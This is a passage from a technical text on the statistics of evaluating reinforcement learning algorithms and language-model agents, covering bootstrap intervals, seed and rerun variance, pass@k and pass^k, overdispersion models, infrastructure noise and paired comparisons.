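A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results already collected. In the stratified version that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, the analyst draws N scores at random from each game's N training runs, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall score from these draws. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the overall scores form the confidence interval.

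Every draw uses the same games, so the interval does not describe performance on other games. To compare two algorithms, the analyst should bootstrap the difference between them, since two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison.

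Researchers disagree about how many training runs bootstrap intervals need. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals worked well with ten runs on each of the 26 games, but were too narrow with three. This is partly because resampling three values understates the variance of their mean by a third on average. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. They tested eight algorithms on 14 classic problems and applied a stricter standard, requiring the intervals for all eight to be right at once. They also averaged all the scores, including the failures. Ten seeds may therefore be enough for a robust summary of many games, but not for ranking many algorithms by their mean scores.

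### The interquartile mean and its alternatives

The interquartile mean pools the training runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average amount by which the scores fall short of 1, counting any score above 1 as no shortfall, so lower is better. In the following invented example, three methods each have eight training runs on one game.

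| Method | Scores | Mean | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

C has the best mean because of a single score. B has the best interquartile mean even though a quarter of its agents learned nothing, and A has the smallest optimality gap.

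Researchers can avoid choosing a single summary score by plotting a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of training runs scoring above each possible threshold. All of method A's agents score above 0.5, compared with 75% of method B's. Above 0.75, the shares are 25% for A and 75% for B. The curves cross, so the better method depends on whether a user needs to reach 0.6 reliably or is aiming for 0.8.

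The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen training run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of another on the same game, averaged over the games. With ties counted as half, B has a 69% probability of improvement over A. Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50–70%. One method had a 40–50% chance of beating the one it was reported to improve on. A probability of 60% is consistent with a real improvement, since a small one will often lose a single comparison, but it shows that the improvement is small relative to the other variation in the scores.

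### Should extreme results count?

Trimming extreme scores is easiest to justify when they come from unusual games. On the longer Atari benchmark of 55 games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond. That one game adds about 0.9 to each algorithm's mean score. The interquartile mean limits the game's influence and has narrower confidence intervals than the median, so researchers need fewer training runs to detect a given improvement.

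Trimming is harder to defend when the extreme scores on a single task are failures of the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a moon-landing game, some agents flew off into space. In another game, a few learned to jump off a cliff every time. Discarding these agents makes DQN look better by hiding one of its main weaknesses. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean for the same reason. Patterson and colleagues add that the interquartile mean's proposers say they meant it for summarizing collections of environments.

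How much a failure matters also depends on how someone will use the algorithm. If a developer can train several agents in simulation and throw away the bad ones, a 30% failure rate raises the average number of training runs needed to get a working agent by about 43%. A robot that has to learn while doing its job has no spare agent to fall back on if training fails.

A reasonable compromise is to use the interquartile mean across games and report each game's failures next to it. A confidence interval cannot replace the report of failures, because it describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as the number of training runs grows, even if the agents still differ as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of scores, which doesn't shrink in this way. On the pendulum task, even a band of one standard deviation around the mean left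 out the 30% of agents that had failed.

### Equal tuning budgets

Before training, a researcher chooses settings such as the network's size and how fast it learns. These choices can matter more than the seed. When Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah, its average score was −1,180 with one network size and 2,201 with another.

A method that gets more tuning therefore has an advantage, even if the tuning doesn't improve it. Suppose that all the settings are equally good and that each one's measured average has a standard error of 2 points. The highest-scoring of 10 settings will look about 3 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 5 points better. A fair comparison gives every algorithm the same number of settings to try and the same number of training runs per setting. The researcher then retrains the winning setting with new seeds and reports only the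 new results.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to search for new RL algorithms, took this last step. On 7 of 9 tasks, the winning programs did slightly worse in the new test than in the search. Retesting removes the bias from the reported score, but Patterson and colleagues warn that the chosen setting may not be the best one, so a narrow interval around its score can still make readers too certain about what the algorithm can achieve. They suggest repeating the whole tuning and testing process to see how much the result changes.

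*RLDISCOVER* also shows that an average over a few seeds can mislead when a task has two possible outcomes. In MountainCar, an agent either reaches the goal and scores about −130 or fails and scores −200. One program averaged −178.6 over three seeds, one of which succeeded, but −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded. In such cases the success rate is more informative than the average.

### Reasoning models

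Since 2024, developers have used RL to train language models to solve problems step by step. In GRPO, a common method, the model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many of the resulting models under uniform conditions. The table shows how much seven of them improved on the small DeepSeek model they started from. The tests are two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, calculated here from the published standard deviations over ten evaluation runs.

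| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 ± 2.1 | 2.4 ± 2.6 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |

The gains of 10–15% that the Open-RS developers had reported on several benchmarks essentially vanished. STILL-3's gain shrank on the newer problems, possibly because its training suited the older ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

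Their verdict on the others is a little too harsh. One of their charts compares the gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much. Measured against that smaller spread, FastCuRL's gains are probably real on both sets of problems, although 30 problems are too few to say much about mathematics in general. RL also did more for some other starting models. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, which was still below the 82.9% of the version Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions.

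This retest varied only the evaluation seeds, and each released model came from one training run. Even DeepScaleR's result therefore shows that one model improved, but not that repeating its training recipe would work as well.

Later studies have repeated training with different seeds and usually found small differences. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.5 points or less for a large model and 0.7–1.0 for a smaller one. *DAGent* (2026), on research agents, reports less than 1.6 points. *SD-Search* (2026), on models that search for facts, found 0.8 points over five seeds. Its method beat one competing method on every seed but was level with another.

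The spread is probably small partly because these models do not start from random weights. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, started three training runs from the same model. The seed affected only which training examples the model saw, their order, and the answers it generated. The final scores differed by at most 0.9 points on each of three benchmarks.

Many claimed improvements are only about 2 points, so even this much variation matters. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO on a small model, using three shared seeds, and found gains of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 1.8 to 2.6. *PRIOR* (2026) tested a new way of preparing a model before RL and also found a gain of 2.1 points with three seeds, but one of the two methods it compared had a standard deviation of 1.08 points,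 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.7. The new method did better on every seed in both papers, but only the first paper's interval excludes zero.

Three seeds also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on RL for language models, accepts a single seed for measurements such as a gain in speed, provided that the tester repeats the timing, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

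*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows why. It compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, testing both on AIME problems. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@256 is the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The table shows the variant's lead over GRPO in percentage points.

| Training seed | Lead in pass@1 | Lead in pass@256 |
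|---|---|---|
| 42 (the main experiment) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The main experiment happened to use the seed with the largest lead on both measures. With the other two seeds, the lead in pass@1 disappears and the lead in pass@256 shrinks but remains. Similarly, *QLPO* (2026), which trains models to give shorter answers, raised accuracy on two models by 0.3 and 0.4 points, less than the variation between seeds. But it shortened the answers by 27% and 49%, far more than a change of seed would explain.

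## Repeated runs of language-model agents

A buyer who tests a finished model can ignore training seeds because the model no longer changes, but its results can vary from run to run. An agent that fixes a bug on one attempt may fail on the next, even with the same instructions and settings. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers still run a coding agent only once per task and report the share of tasks it solved.

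### Why identical attempts turn out differently

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature, T, shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, because each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T). Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have about 88% and 12% at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

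Rounding can make a language model's output vary between runs, even if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the order varies mainly because servers process users' requests in batches of varying size, and the size affects how the chip splits up its sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

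Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time from 26 seconds to 42, even with the faster of two versions.

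Such differences hardly matter in a factual answer, but they can decide whether an agent succeeds, because each choice affects what it reads and does next. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework, in which the task was to let programmers loop directly over a "Paginator", which divides a long list into pages. Two attempts by the same model at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. Then the first began to "search for the Paginator class" and the second to "check the Django source code". Both used the same search command, but the first looked only in the file where it assumed the class would be, while the second searched the whole directory. The first attempt put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second found the right place and passed.

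One pair of attempts can't prove that the choice of words caused the failure, since the two runs could also have diverged later. But the pattern of similar plans with different details seems to be common. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured it across repeated runs of tool-using agents. The sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, while the details passed to the tools, such as search queries and dates, averaged 0.69.

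Setting the temperature to 0 delays the point at which repeated runs diverge but does not prevent it. For one agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 at temperature 1 to token 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in an attempt that runs to thousands of tokens. They expect longer tasks to amplify the variation. That seems right for the text, but the variance of a pass-or-fail result on one task never exceeds 0.25, however long the attempt. Longer tasks make a score noisier if they bring the chance of success closer to 50%, or if their cost forces the tester to use fewer of them.

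### Sixty thousand attempts on one benchmark

The study by Bjarnason and colleagues is the most thorough measurement of this noise for coding agents. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the code to resolve each issue, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI has since found design flaws and contamination in this benchmark and no longer considers it a meaningful measure of coding ability. These faults are less of a problem for studying how scores vary than for interpreting the scores themselves.

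The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. One scaffold, nano-agent, is the researchers' own minimal design. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers used it in training. The researchers ran each of the six combinations at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest (0.6 for Qwen, 1.0 for DeepSWE and 0.2 for Devstral). Each of the twelve resulting configurations ran ten times through 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average score in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

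| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation is more useful than this gap because the gap tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average.

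Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but an estimate from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 can also change the skill the tester wants to measure. It lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, and made no clear difference to Devstral's. Testers should therefore run an agent at the temperature its users will choose.

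Newer models' scores don't obviously vary less between reruns. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the two models whose scores had a standard deviation of about one point were GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Many papers claim improvements of this size from single runs. Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, describes a system of four agents that help diagnose rare diseases. Only one of them affects the ranking of possible diagnoses, so removing the others can have no real effect on it. When Chen reran the system with other agents removed, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first still moved by up to 2.4 points. If the design had been less clear, a developer could easily have credited that change to the missing agent.

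### Solving a task at least once, or every time

The average score over repeated runs estimates pass@1, the chance of solving a task in one attempt. The same runs can also estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent attempts a task N times and succeeds c times. Then

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)]

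pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(N, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. If a task has three successes in ten runs and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The task therefore contributes 231/252, or 0.92, to pass@5. It contributes zero to pass^5, because no choice of five runs contains five successes.

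Counting the combinations avoids the biases that come from using the observed success rate directly. With the observed rate of 0.3, the direct calculation of pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. On average, this method underestimates pass@k, and the matching method for pass^k overestimates it.

DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the chance that five attempts at a randomly chosen task include both a success and a failure. It was 37% for DeepSWE and 27% for Devstral-2.

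The largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The study's introduction calls this figure the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, which can't be right, because DeepSWE's gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, such as writing code that has a complete set of tests. Otherwise the user has several answers and no easy way to pick the right one. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for 95 known security flaws in real software, with four passes each. Four passes found about 12–20 more of the flaws than one pass. But even after the researchers merged duplicates, the models reported 3.4 to 4.1 findings for each known flaw they recovered, and a person would have to review them all.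 Some of the findings that matched no known flaw may also have been genuine, since the researchers checked only for the 95.

Retries also help less when they all come from the same model, because a model tends to miss the same things each time. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the top four models together found 68 on average.

Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that will do the same job repeatedly without supervision. A user who saw only DeepSWE's 34.4% score might expect it to handle a third of such jobs reliably, but it succeeded on all five attempts for fewer than a sixth of the tasks.

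### How many runs a comparison needs

Let s be the standard deviation of an agent's total score from run to run. The average of n runs has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between two agents' averages has a variance of 2s²/n if both have the same s. For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of getting there, the true gap d must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold:

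d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This is the same as the formula for training seeds, with V equal to 2s². For s = 1.5 and d = 2, it gives 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. For d = 1, it gives 35.3, or 36 runs. Both match the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues publish for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment:

| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs to detect a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
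|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 3 |

The entries of 1 and 2 are too low for most testers, because the formula assumes that s is already known. A tester who has to estimate s from the same runs needs about ten runs instead of nine to detect the 2-point gap with a t-test, and two runs per agent are far too few to estimate s reliably. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, which is reasonable here because eleven of the twelve configurations were compatible with a normal curve. With ten runs, however, a test can detect only large departures from normality.

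With one run per agent and s = 1.5, the test will usually detect a true gap only if it is at least about 6 points. But repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Nine runs of each of two agents on 500 tasks add up to 9,000 attempts, and attempts in this study used about 426,000 tokens on average.

A smaller benchmark doesn't reduce the total number of attempts needed. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, s would rise from 1.5 to about 3.4 points, and each agent would need 45 runs to detect a 2-point gap, which is again 4,500 attempts. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard requires five attempts per task and shows a margin of error next to each score. In version 2.1, its top two entries scored 83.4% and 83.1%, with margins of about 2 points, so their order is very weak evidence of which agent is better.

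### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

The simplest model of repeated attempts is the binomial, in which every attempt is an independent coin toss with the same chance of success. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this model predicts, especially with agents. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion.

The beta-binomial model allows for it by giving each task its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Two numbers describe that distribution: its mean μ, and a concentration κ. A large κ puts all the probabilities close to μ, which brings back the binomial. A small κ pushes most of them toward 0 or 1, so an agent either nearly always solves a task or nearly always fails it. The number of successes in k attempts then has a variance of

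kμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (k − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The part before the square brackets is the binomial variance. The intraclass correlation from the sports and GAIA calculations equals 1/(κ + 1) in this model. The chance that all k attempts succeed is the product of (μκ + j)/(κ + j) for j from 0 to k − 1, and replacing μ with 1 − μ gives the chance that they all fail.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how inaccurate the simple binomial's predictions can be. The predictions below use each agent's pass@1 as μ. The beta-binomial also uses a fitted κ of 0.67 for DeepSWE and 0.39 for Devstral.

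| | DeepSWE in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@5, observed | 53% | 76% |
| Binomial prediction | 88% | 99% |
| Beta-binomial prediction | 54% | 76% |
| Pass^5, observed | 16% | 49% |
| Binomial prediction | 0.5% | 10% |
| Beta-binomial prediction | 17% | 50% |

One fitted number per agent reproduces both results quite well. It also predicts the standard deviation of the agent's score from run to run, which was not used in the fitting. The predictions are 1.3 points for DeepSWE and 1.1 for Devstral, against observed values of 1.5 and 1.1.

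A binomial model that gives every task the same chance of success predicts a larger run-to-run standard deviation for DeepSWE, at 2.1 points. When results cluster by task, the total score varies less between reruns of the same benchmark, but the number of successes varies more from task to task. A claim that scores are overdispersed is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it refers to benchmark totals or to successes per task.

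Buran and Čadek use a better baseline than equal chances, a Rasch model in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Adding the beta-binomial still improved the fit markedly on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and on Toolathlon, a test of tool-using agents. The agents' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

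The remaining excess could have two causes. An agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task for its general ability, perhaps because it knows the software involved, and this is a stable part of its skill. Or the repeated runs may not be independent, for example because they all took place during the same hour on an overloaded server. A single κ can't distinguish between these causes, but repeating the task on other days can, since a stable strength or weakness will persist and an overloaded server probably won't.

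### More runs or more tasks

By the law of total variance, the average score over M tasks with N runs each has a variance of (B + W/N)/M, where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. Increasing N can therefore reduce this variance by at most a factor of 1 + W/B compared with one run per task.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. The median limit was 1.34, so unlimited reruns would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Reruns would help so little because about 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs. With only 99 problems, even five runs of each were not enough to separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

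These models wrote each program in one go, at a temperature of 0.3. Agents may gain more from repeated runs. In the beta-binomial model, W/B equals κ, so the limit is about 1.7 for DeepSWE in R2E-Gym and 1.4 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. For DeepSWE, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by 23%.

If new tasks cost nothing beyond the attempts themselves, a tester who wants to know about tasks in general should run each one once and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks. But someone has to write a task and check that its tests work. Suppose that this costs c_task, and one attempt costs c_run. The total cost is M(c_task + N × c_run), and the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

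N = √[(W/B) × (c_task/c_run)]

If a new task costs as much as 100 attempts, this gives eight runs per task for an agent like DeepSWE and six for one like Devstral. The exact number is not critical. In Zhou and colleagues' data, using five runs widened the interval by only 1.3% when the best number was 16, and by 9% when it was 1.6. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, because one run per task can't show how much of the variance comes from tasks and how much from reruns.

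More runs are the better choice when the tester cares about the benchmark's own tasks, since B then drops out. They are also more useful when the tester compares two agents on the same tasks. Wang points out that pairing the results by task can remove much of the noise from task difficulty, which leaves the agents' own randomness as a larger share of the remaining noise.

### Computing resources and other hidden differences

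Testing two agents under different conditions throughout creates a systematic error that more runs can't remove. A difference in scores may be luck if a rerun with identical settings could have reversed it. If only a change of settings would move the score, the agents were not tested under the same conditions.

Memory limits are a well-measured example of how infrastructure can affect an agent's score. Terminal-Bench runs each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

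Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level mostly prevented infrastructure errors in attempts that would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points but the success rate rose by almost 4, so the agent must also have been solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented. On one statistics task, some models first install a large set of data-science tools, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's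 standard library and need far less memory.

At the strict limit, luck determines whether a brief spike in memory use kills a particular attempt. The limit itself is a hidden difference, because it sets the odds for every attempt. Neither setting is wrong, since a strict limit rewards programs that use little memory and a generous one rewards agents that make good use of resources. But a score under one is a poor guide to a score under the other.

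Anthropic also tried up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. If those attempts varied about as much as Devstral's or DeepSWE's, the gain is no more than about two standard errors, so this evidence for an effect is weaker, though the score did rise with each increase in memory.

The time of day when an agent runs can add either luck or bias to its score. Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated over the day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it did not measure the effect. These fluctuations are luck and will average out if testers spread every agent's runs over several days, but they bias the comparison if one agent runs at night and another at the busiest hour. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented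 and matched their settings.

A change of scaffold can matter far more than memory. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in nano-agent and 34.9% over ten runs in R2E-Gym, a gap of nearly 29 points that luck can't explain. The effect was smaller in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, where Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found differences of 0–8 points for the same model. Eight points is only four tasks, so much of that difference may be chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which can greatly affect cost.

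Two scores on the same benchmark can also cover different tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. An agent that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

Repairs to a benchmark have a similar effect. The maintainers changed 28 tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that pass rates rose most on tasks where agents had failed because of unclear requirements, mismatched resources or software that had changed since the task was written. Snorkel AI, which contributed to the work, compared 14 combinations of agent and model on the old and new versions and found the largest gain, 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

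Since then, Terminal-Bench has adopted version numbers that show which old scores remain valid. A change in the first number, as in the move to 4.0, means the tasks or resources have changed and every agent must run again. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so the maintainers can regrade the stored attempts. A change in the third leaves the old scores valid. Version 4.0 also gives every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

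## Testing every agent on the same random draws

Matching the test settings removes a bias, but one agent can still get easier tasks or better cards than another. Testers can cancel much of this luck with a paired comparison, in which they give every agent the same tasks, cards or simulated events and average the differences between their results. When the agents share a simulation's random draws, statisticians call the method common random numbers.

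### Why pairing works

If A and B are two agents' scores, the variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. It equals the correlation between the scores times their standard deviations. It is zero if the agents face independent draws.

Suppose each agent's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. With independent draws, the difference between two agents' scores has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation of 14.1. If the agents share their draws and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 200 − 160 = 40 and the standard deviation to 6.3. The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so sharing draws gives the same precision with a fifth of the runs.

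When both agents' scores have the same standard deviation, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 minus the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged. If the correlation is negative, because the draws that help one agent hurt the other, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

### Two agents on one benchmark

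Agents on a benchmark usually face the same tasks, so pairing only requires saving each agent's result on each task. In this invented example, two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 46 | 14 |
| A fails | 4 | 36 |

Agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 50. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from −3.7 to 23.7. A paired calculation uses the difference on each task, which is zero for the 82 tasks where the agents got the same result. This reduces the standard error to 4.1 points and gives an interval from 1.9 to 18.1, which favors A because it excludes zero.

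*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language models and suggests publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. One of its examples understates the benefit of pairing. For two models whose scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, the paper concludes that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. The paper's formula actually gives 1/12, so detecting a 3-point gap takes about 727 questions instead of the 969 that Miller calculates.

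A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's score alone, which is about half the unpaired variance. On HumanEval, pairing lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to 2–4 points.

A leaderboard can't show the error in every comparison with one error bar per agent, because the correlation between scores differs from pair to pair. Two versions of the same agent may get the same result on nearly every task, but match a rival's results much less often. Readers can calculate the error for a given pair only if the leaderboard publishes each agent's result on each task.

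### Sharing a simulation's seed

In a simulated world, a tester can also repeat the chance events by reusing the seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, did this in a model economy of 100 households, where a program learned to set taxes. One version of the program could also pay a basic income. For each of three goals given to the program, Sharma ran both versions on the same 22 seeds. The correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

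When the goal combined output and equality, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairing gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which is almost five times as wide, so matching the paired precision with independent seeds would have taken roughly 20 times as many runs.

The large gain is surprising because those seeds controlled training as well as testing, and pairing by training seed gave almost no gain in Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment. Sharma tentatively suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income changes little else. Other training methods may not work this way, so a tester should measure the correlation in a pilot before relying on it.

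Even when the environment is identical, the agent's own randomness limits the gain from sharing random draws. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained an agent to use office software whose tools sometimes failed, and split the variance of its results into the part due to the schedule of failures and the rest. For two attempts by the same agent, sharing a schedule removes exactly the first part from the variance of the difference between their results. With two different agents, the gain also depends on whether the same failures hurt both.

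### Duplicate play

In a two-player card game, a good hand for one player puts the other at a disadvantage. Duplicate play corrects for this by playing each deal twice, with the seats exchanged the second time, so that each side plays both hands. A program can play the second round with its memory of the first erased, but a person can't forget the first round, so a human side needs two players who don't communicate.

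The University of Alberta used this format when its poker program Polaris played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in July 2007. Each man played a separate copy of Polaris at two-player limit Texas Hold'em, and Laak received the cards that Polaris held against Eslami (University of Alberta, *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, 2007). The human team, the program's team, the arbiter and the administrators contributed seeds for the shuffles, so no single party could determine the cards. The table shows the humans' winnings at stakes of $10 and $20.

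| Session | Eslami | Laak | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$395 | −$465 | −$70 |
| 2 | −$2,495 | +$1,570 | −$925 |
| 3 | −$635 | +$1,455 | +$820 |
| 4 | +$460 | +$110 | +$570 |
| Total | −$2,275 | +$2,670 | +$395 |

The humans won two sessions, lost one and tied one, under rules that counted any session within $250 of even as a tie. But over the 3,990 duplicated hands (1,995 deals, each played twice), the University of Alberta found no statistically significant difference in skill.

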